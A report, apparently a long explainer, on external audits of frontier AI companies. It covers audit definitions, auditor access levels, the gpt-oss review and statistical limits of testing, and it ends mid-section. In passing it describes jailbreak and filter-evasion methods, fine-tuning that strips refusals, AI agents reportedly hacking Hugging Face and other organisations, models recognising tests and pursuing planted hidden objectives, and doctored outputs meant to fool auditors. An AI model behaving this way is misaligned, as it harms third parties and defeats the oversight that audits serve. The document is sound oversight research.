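# External audits of frontier AI companies: what outsiders have been allowed to check, and what would make an audit meaningful

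## What counts as an external audit of an AI company?

In an external audit of an AI company, an independent party uses non-public information to check the company's claims and practices against evidence and a stated standard. Investors have long relied on such audits for company accounts, but in AI the practice is young and people use the word "audit" loosely. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Auditors and evaluators do different jobs. An evaluator may test a model for a week over the internet without ever learning how the company decided to release it, which an auditor in the full sense would also want to know. Krywko wrote the same month in *Can independent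 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

### The companies and their claims

A frontier AI company develops general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples of frontier companies.

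A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run, inspect and modify the model. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at some point during training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights and can add a new skill or remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. API access lets outsiders send inputs to a model and read its outputs through a software connection, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

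AI companies make safety claims about a model's abilities (it does not know enough to help with a cyberattack), its safeguards (it knows enough, but filters block the answer), its tendencies (it does not deceive its users) and the company itself (a thief could not easily copy the weights). These claims appear in several kinds of document. A safety framework sets out in advance the level of dangerous ability at which the company will add protections. A system card, usually published with each major model, reports the company's tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the company argues, with evidence, how large the remaining danger is. An early example is Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These documents vary considerably in detail. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor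 overall right now".

### One claim, five kinds of check

Suppose a company writes in a system card that its model cannot substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, uses a very similar sentence as a sample claim. Five activities could bear on that claim, and people often call all of them audits.

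An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Here the evaluator might ask the model questions about laboratory protocols and compare its score with that of trained biologists. "Substantially" implies a comparison, so a more direct test would have one group of novices plan the work with the model and another with only a search engine. Somebody still has to decide what the scores from either test mean. The Frontier Model Forum warns that questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The company also wrote "cannot", but Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. A good result therefore supports the claim only to the extent that the testers tried hard to find bad behaviour, although a single bad result can refute it.

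Red teaming is a deliberate attack on a system by people who use the methods of a real adversary. It matters most when a model has dangerous knowledge that refusals and filters keep from a novice. Red-teamers look for wording that gets past the refusals (a "jailbreak"), weaken the refusals over a long conversation, or write a chemical compound in an unusual notation that the filter may not recognise. They need the model with its safeguards on. An evaluator measuring the model's underlying knowledge may need a version with few refusals or none, so a reassuring result from one set-up is little evidence about the other. The Forum concedes that attackers may find the most dangerous methods only after release, when far more people are trying.

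Verification means confirming whether a specific statement is true, and it often starts from the company's own evidence. A verifier would rerun a sample of the company's biology tests with the same prompts and scoring, check that the tested checkpoint is the one customers use, and assess whether the conclusion follows from the scores. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, agreed with OpenAI to assess four written claims. One, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Few claims are stated in a form this easy to check. Brundage and colleagues attribute the scarcity of verification partly to vague company statements. The sample sentence has the same problem, because a verifier can't confirm it until the company says who counts as a novice and how much help is substantial.

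A compliance review compares a company's conduct with a rule, which may be a law, an industry standard or the company's own framework. For example, a reviewer might check whether staff ran the biology tests before release, as the framework requires, or who was told and who signed off when a score came close to the threshold. The reviewer can check this from release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions, without access to the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, creates material for this kind of check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. A company can pass a compliance review and still be wrong about its model if the framework requires too little.

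An incident investigation works backwards from an event. If a novice did get usable instructions, investigators would read the conversation logs, find the safeguard that failed and ask why earlier tests missed the weakness. The best-known case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated, spending a total of six days on site at OpenAI.

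### A demanding definition

Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general word for work of this sort and reserve "audit" for something narrower. Frontier AI auditing, in their definition, joins two tasks. An independent party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims, and it evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. For both it has deep and secure access to non-public information. (They use "evaluation" more widely than the sense above, so that it takes in the study of organisations as well as tests of models.)

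The definition excludes most of what outsiders do. Academics who test a public chatbot have no inside information. A specialist group that runs its own biology tests before a release may have some, but it usually doesn't compare the company's conduct with a standard.

It also makes the company, more than any one model, the subject of the audit, and the bioweapon claim shows why. Auditors could correctly find that the flagship model cannot help the novice, and the company could still be dangerous on this point. Its researchers may be using an internal version that has no refusals. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after the test. A user may split the project into harmless-looking questions across several accounts, or a thief may copy the weights and run the model without filters. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion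 about the whole.

They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and the software around them. Records of chip use could reveal a large undisclosed training run. Governance covers who makes decisions, who writes the documents and what incentives the writers face, which auditors need to know to judge how far to trust the documents. Besides weapons, the risks in scope include unintended system behavior, theft of weights or data, and harms from chatbot use, such as emotional dependence.

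Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in this sense did not yet exist. But they also count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. Presumably they mean that there were a few early examples of audits at the lowest level, but none of the full practice.

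Some of the proposal's backers have a stake in it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to carry them out. But the argument does not depend much on who makes it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage bases it on the premise that companies should not check their own safety work, whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one.

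### What the companies' association has in mind

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its August 2025 report covers "third-party assessment" and explicitly excludes broader auditing and reviews of regulatory compliance. According to the Forum, an outsider can confirm a developer's own tests, probe the model with independent methods, or supply expertise and labour the developer lacks. The last of these is barely a check, because a biologist who helps design the company's weapons test is helping to produce the safety claim. When a system card mentions "external experts", it may mean only this kind of help.

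Confirmation can still be thorough. The Forum describes reviewers who rerun whole test suites, ask whether a test measures what its designers intended, and trace the argument from the evidence to the decision to release. As described, this is close to what Brundage and colleagues mean by verification. The two disagree mostly about who controls the assessment. The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work rather than replacing it, that developers should engage assessors at the times and depths likely to be most useful, and that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to choose its own methods and criteria, and to widen the inquiry in response to what it finds.

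The Forum has reasons for its caution. Company staff know their systems best, few outside groups have both the skills and the security, and a detailed description of a safeguard can help an attacker defeat it. But under the Forum's approach, the company being examined largely judges for itself how much information is "necessary". The report describes what member companies do or have considered, but sets no standard for them. As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists no later report devoted to the subject.

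### Internal audit

Many large companies also have an internal audit function, which can be confused with an external audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a part of management that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. By design, it has unrestricted access to internal information, which most outsiders don't get. A company may hire an outside firm to do some or all of this work, so an audit isn't external just because an outside firm carries it out. The better test is whether people outside the company can rely on the result to judge the company's claims.

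An internal auditor could examine the bioweapon claim more closely than any outsider, but the public might never learn the result. Companies also hold certificates under security schemes such as ISO and SOC 2, which support claims about information security but not about whether a model can help a novice with a pathogen. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any existing check covered a frontier company's governance as a whole or whether the company followed its own safety framework.

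### Who does the checking

The head of one nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on outside checks told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The rest of this report focuses mainly on these assessors.

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that, by METR's own account, publishes evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how well safeguards work.
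- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, and so the obvious candidate to examine the sample claim.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave; in November 2026 it agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
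- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, in some cases before release. AISI (2026) also reports that an international network of such bodies has completed its first guidance on best practice, meant to support third-party evaluators.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar testing from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce charged it in June 2025 with developing guidelines for the security of AI systems and helping industry to write voluntary standards.

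### Three questions to ask of any audit

An auditor's access can range from a model's inputs and outputs alone ("black-box") to its weights and internal computations ("white-box"), and is also limited by time. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing".

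According to thezvi, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI allows it to publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and CAISI found safety problems in pre-release tests, and developers then addressed them. When a system card mentions an unnamed evaluator in a line or two, readers cannot tell whether the result changed the model, the company's claim or the release date.

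## How does an audit differ from releasing a model's weights?

People call an AI company "open" either because it publishes a model's weights, so that anyone can have a copy, or because it lets chosen outsiders examine a model it keeps private, sometimes with access to the company's records and staff. A company can do either without the other. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its weights but discloses fairly little about itself, while Anthropic keeps its weights private but had METR review its report on sabotage risk.

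### Open weights and open source

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. The developer gives up this control by publishing the weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run, adapt and redistribute them, and the developer cannot recall them.

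The computing power needed to run an open model varies widely. The larger of OpenAI's two open models fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Few people outside well-equipped laboratories can run Kimi K3 themselves, but others can pay a hosting company to run it.

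"Open source" is a stricter term. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, users must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Some of the data can stay private. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Initiative gives the example of medical AI, where the law may let a developer train on records but not share them.

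The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024) that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition of open source AI that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data, and that requiring all of it would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. That answer seems reasonable for modifying a model but less convincing for checking one, because a developer's description of its data is another company claim that somebody would have to verify.

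Many well-known open-weight models don't meet even this definition. When volunteers tested the definition, the research models Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because parts were missing or the legal terms were incompatible. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, went much further, with six models, 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and the code. The team notes that developers rarely release the data and decisions behind open-weight models. Because releases differ so much, the European Open Source AI Index lists weights, data, training code and documentation separately. Releasing these things does not make a model safe, and the Initiative says its definition does not try to enforce responsible development.

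### What published weights let anyone do

Releasing a model's weights lets two groups of outsiders run the same test on the same file and compare results, whereas a company can change a closed model or limit how people use it. Testers can also do less without the weights. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says they ran only a selection of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. Moonshot released the weights four days after the report, which allowed anyone with the hardware to test further.

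Outsiders can also fine-tune the model, which matters most for claims about safeguards. A tester who has the weights can train the refusals away, instead of needing the company to switch off the safeguards as with a closed model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to OpenAI's own model by rewarding it for answering dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. A claim that an open-weight model "refuses" such requests therefore applies only to the version people download, which an attacker can change.

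A tester can also inspect the model's internal computations, for example to look for signs that it recognises that it is being tested, although how much this adds to ordinary testing is a separate question.

Finally, nobody needs permission to publish tests of released weights. Two weeks after Kimi K3's weights appeared, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model as Moonshot hosted it, behind a filter, with the published weights on another company's servers. Testers can't make that comparison with a closed model. But Agarwal used the model's step-by-step reasoning in only one of the two set-ups, so the filter may not be the cause of a difference between them. Despite its title, the work is an evaluation. No one has to check such work before it is published, although other people with the weights can rerun it.

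### What the weights leave hidden

Outsiders cannot reliably work out from a model's weights what data it was trained on. OpenAI describes the data for gpt-oss as trillions of tokens (fragments of text) focused on science, coding and general knowledge, and says it filtered out hazardous biological material. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect of that cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose training data had no such cut. Relative to their general ability, the two models did about equally well on biology, so an outsider who tested gpt-oss on the subject would probably not have guessed that OpenAI had removed anything.

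Without the training data, outsiders also learn less from the tests they can repeat, because a model may score well on a public benchmark partly by having memorized the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Releasing a model's weights also doesn't reveal what the company rewarded during training. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed model, it concluded that the model involved no "risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Someone with the weights could have examined the architecture, but would have had to guess at the incentives from the model's behaviour. METR had sensitive information from OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement.

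The weights of one model reveal even less about the rest of the company. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating another system, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology. By OpenAI's account, gpt-oss did not reach that level. Outsiders can't learn from a download which models the staff use internally, how the company monitors and protects them, what incidents it has had, or who approved a release.

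Publishing weights is also a poor indicator of how much else a company discloses. In Wan and colleagues' index, which covers 100 kinds of disclosure, two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were far more influential, averaged 30, below the average of about 41 for all the companies.

The table sorts typical safety claims by who could check them. The right-hand column assumes auditors have the access that Brundage and colleagues want for them, including access to training processes, records of computing use, governance records and staff interviews. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, no auditor had all of this access.

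| Safety claim | Checkable from weights | Checkable by an audit with internal access |
|---|---|---|
| The released model lacks a dangerous capability | Partly: anyone can fine-tune and test it, and one success refutes the claim | Partly: auditors can also examine the company's own strongest attempts |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Yes, including how cheaply further training removes the refusals | Yes |
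| Filters and account monitoring stop misuse of the company's own service | No | Yes, from tests of the live system and its logs |
| The company removed hazardous material from the training data | Hardly: tests of knowledge are weak evidence | Yes, from the data and the filtering code |
| Training did not reward deception | Only indirectly, from behaviour | Largely, from the reward code and training records |
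| The company uses no more dangerous model internally | No | Largely, from computing records and interviews |
| A thief could not easily copy unreleased weights | No | Largely, from security tests and records |
| The company has disclosed its serious incidents | No | Partly: logs and staff may be incomplete |
| The company followed its safety framework when it decided to release | No | Yes, from records of the decision |

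### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 involved both kinds of openness. OpenAI wrote that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after releasing the weights, so it first tried to estimate how dangerous, at worst, others could make the larger model.

OpenAI's staff tested gpt-oss by acting as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version to browse the web and answer biology questions and another to solve hacking puzzles. Some of the biology material consisted of laboratory protocols into which a different model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. Wallace and colleagues call this method malicious fine-tuning.

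They then compared the biology version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High". In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Of the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, though often by little. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the dangerous biological capability already public, and said that their results contributed to the decision to release it. Because they had not fine-tuned the rival open models, they may well have overstated how much gpt-oss added.

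The accuracy of an estimate like this depends on the quality of the simulated attack. Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the fine-tuning data and how the method had worked on o4-mini, and they had a one-hour session with the researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that would help draw out dangerous capabilities or add tests, that were relevant to catastrophic risk, and that it could carry out in 14 business days. METR gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

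METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine, but the adopted recommendations in METR's table add up to eight, including five of the six highly urgent ones.

Some of the changes were substantial. Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so the case for calling a similar model less than "High" depended heavily on this test. OpenAI added training data that resembled the test to improve its simulated attacker's score. It also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models.

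The sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI state clear criteria for "High". OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised it again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR counts the recommendation as partly addressed. OpenAI's model card says the company clarified its criteria, which is probably why one count of the changes is nine and the other eight.

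OpenAI also reported that all the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. These totals are inconsistent with METR's figures, because subtracting METR's share leaves the other two reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some recommendations, but readers can't tell. It explained why it turned down three urgent ones. For example, it declined to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best one, because it expected little gain from full reruns.

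METR published its account in October, eleven weeks after the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval. In discussing the missing criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one. It removed that reference at OpenAI's request and says the removal did not change its conclusions.

Anyone who doubts OpenAI's estimate can now take the weights and try a stronger attack. They would have to build most of it themselves, because OpenAI sensibly withheld its fine-tuned versions, which it had trained with internal software and some internal data. A successful attack could show that the model is more dangerous than OpenAI found, but not that it reaches "High" by OpenAI's standard, because OpenAI has not published the threshold.

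### Can either replace the other?

The main argument that release is a better check than an audit is that outsiders don't need the company's permission to examine the model. The Open Source Initiative claims in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that open source AI provides information essential for auditing systems and speeds up safety research. A company that invites reviewers can choose them, narrow their question and ask for changes to what they write. OpenAI did all three with gpt-oss, even though it was fairly generous by the field's standards. It has no such control over people who download the model. Release also protects against bad reviewers, because others can rerun their tests on the same weights, whereas readers of a confidential audit mostly have to trust the auditor.

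Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so releasing them is a poor way to find out whether release is safe. On 23 July 2026, AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned. That may have been defensible, because the model did much worse than the leading American ones, reaching step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for them. Still, anyone who now finds a more serious problem in the weights can warn potential victims but cannot get the model withdrawn.

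Releasing a model's weights also leaves most questions about the company unanswered. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said it planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity", partly from information it would request from the companies. Published models could not supply that information.

Brundage and colleagues restrict their auditing framework to closed-weight models. The framework is partly meant to get around access problems that publishing the weights can remove, and they note that safeguards and governance also work differently for open models. A company that publishes weights still needs an audit. If anything, there is more reason for an outsider to examine the evidence and the decision beforehand, because publication is irreversible.

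An audit and a weight release cannot replace each other. When a company publishes a model's weights, auditors may not need to negotiate access to that model, and the public can test their findings about it. But only people with access to the company can check its unreleased models, its security and its decisions. A company that intends to publish weights should get the audit first, while it can still decide not to publish them.

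## How much access does an auditor need to test a safety claim?

An auditor of a closed model sees only what the company agrees to show, and how much the auditor needs to see depends on the claim. An auditor who can only type requests and read answers can test fairly well whether a filter blocks requests for nerve agents, because that claim is about the system's output. The claim that a model does not deceive its users is harder to test this way, because it is also about why the model answers as it does, and two models can give identical answers for different reasons.

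### What each kind of access allows

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They distinguish black-box access, which covers only the model's inputs and outputs, from grey-box access, which adds a partial view of its internal computations, and full white-box access. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort specific permissions under similar headings in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

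Their black-box category is broader than the name suggests. It can include several checkpoints, a switch that turns off the filters, a "helpful-only" version that the company never trained to refuse, and the raw chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. When the public version declines to answer, the helpful-only version and the chain of thought can help show whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

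A black-box auditor can test only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the results depend on how well the auditor chooses those inputs. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on Casper's paper, add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

Grey-box access makes the sampling more efficient. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every candidate token a probability. An auditor who can read those probabilities can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce one. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the worst the model can do.

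With white-box access, the auditor can read and alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers. The auditor can also use gradients to search for an attack instead of guessing at one. Gradients show how small changes to the activations or the weights would change the output. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something can look for internal signs of it. Charnock and colleagues include direct access to the safety filters in white-box access, so that the auditor can test them separately from the model.

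Documents and data help most with questions of cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR set out what an independent investigation of such behaviour would need. According to The Decoder, METR's list included running classifiers over the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened during training. METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

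### Three access levels and the word "appropriate"

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. It does name three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

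| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and removable filters | Adds token probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective and full access to the filters |
| Training data | Topics excluded, dual-use topics included | As AL1 | Detailed contents and how the company selected them |
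| Company's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or a release that depends on the result |
| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

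This is the researchers' reading of the Code, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently. They treat AL1 as the minimum and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is too little time to meet even AL1, the lowest access level. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, since companies can provide most of that access through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers. AL3 was mostly hypothetical when they wrote, because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

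Papers already define the access levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, but places the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) in AL2. Charnock and colleagues place both in AL1. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" should therefore still ask what it includes.

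### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1% of attempts to get weapons instructions from its model succeed. An auditor makes *n* independent attempts, and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, or (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, this bound is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

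If an auditor runs 300 trials and sees no bad results, the auditor can claim that the rate of bad results is under 1%. Claiming a rate under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no bad results. A single bad result in *n* trials raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one in 300 supports only a claim of under 1.6%.

Running 30,000 trials is feasible when each one is a short question, but much less so when each one is an AI agent working for hours, and rare failures by agents can be serious. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had got online and then broken into a real organisation's systems. If each incident was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, an auditor who ran 300 similar trials would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing such an incident,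 and one who ran 30,000 would still have had slightly more than a 50% chance of seeing none.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones. If the auditor asks single questions in English while real attackers spread a request over forty messages in another language, the bound applies only to the auditor's questions.

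The auditor learns less from these trials if the model can recognise a test. If it recognises 90% of the trials and behaves perfectly in those, only about 30 of the 300 carry any information about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises all of them, the auditor has learned nothing about real use. More trials of the same kind won't show how many the model recognises, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its internal state.

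### A search for a planted objective

To measure whether access helps, researchers need a case in which they already know the right answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then pursued whatever it had been taught that reward models rate highly, which is not always what a user wants. Four teams who knew nothing about this training looked for worrying behaviour in the model and tried to find the causes.

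Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used interpretability tools, tried to provoke the behaviour and searched the data. The fourth team had only API access and did not find it.

This experiment is probably the most direct evidence that an auditor with deep access can find things that an auditor without it misses. But it covered only one model and four teams. The team that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The objective was also planted through training material written for the purpose, which gave a team searching the data something to find. An unwanted objective that emerged by accident might leave much less evidence in the data.

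### When data or compute can replace access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, try to measure separately how much each resource helps an auditor. In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. They vary the depth of its access to a model, the number of queries it gets and its size, which represents computing power. They record the probe's best score on the auditing task for every combination of the three.

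Combinations of access and queries that score equally well form a curve. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more queries. If extra queries never move the auditor to a higher-scoring curve, they don't help with that task. The scores are lower bounds, because a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources.

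One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of many sizes. Making the probe larger cut its average error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes of at least moderate size, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to average.

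Another task was to detect when a developer doctors its classifier's answers. The developer secretly returned the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to flip the prediction while keeping the classifier's confidence about the same. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random doctored answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

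When the probe had access only to the final prediction, it stayed at about 0.5, even with more data and computing power. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05 more. More outputs could not make up for missing access, because the developer had picked each false output to look plausible. A developer could in principle fake the internal layers too, but it would have to make them all consistent with one another.

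The task closest to frontier auditing was detecting lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, a system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe had to detect the lies without access to that prompt. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer.

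More data closed most of the gap between limited and full access, although this varied by model. A probe using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where full access raised the score by 0.21. Mistral was the only model on which more data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who set an access rule after testing Gemma would have set the wrong rule for Mistral.

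These figures are a limited guide to how much access an auditor needs. The classifiers in the fairness and doctoring experiments took only five input features. The probes learned from labelled examples of lies, which an auditor of a new frontier model would not have. The study used "compute" to mean the size of the probe, so its finding that compute rarely helped with lies or doctored answers does not show that an auditor can do without money to run long tests. The deepest access it tested was to hidden layers, not to fine-tuning, weights or training data, so the steeply diminishing returns after one layer do not contradict what Marks and colleagues found.

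Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Their main example is a backdoor, which a black-box auditor may miss even with the full training dataset. But they also accept that token probabilities can partly make up for a short timetable, because the auditor then needs fewer samples. The two papers are compatible, despite their apparent disagreement, if the possible substitutions depend on the claim being tested. More queries can reasonably substitute for other access when the claim is about a model's average output, but they substitute poorly when somebody, or the model itself, has reason to make the outputs look good.

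### The case for looking inside

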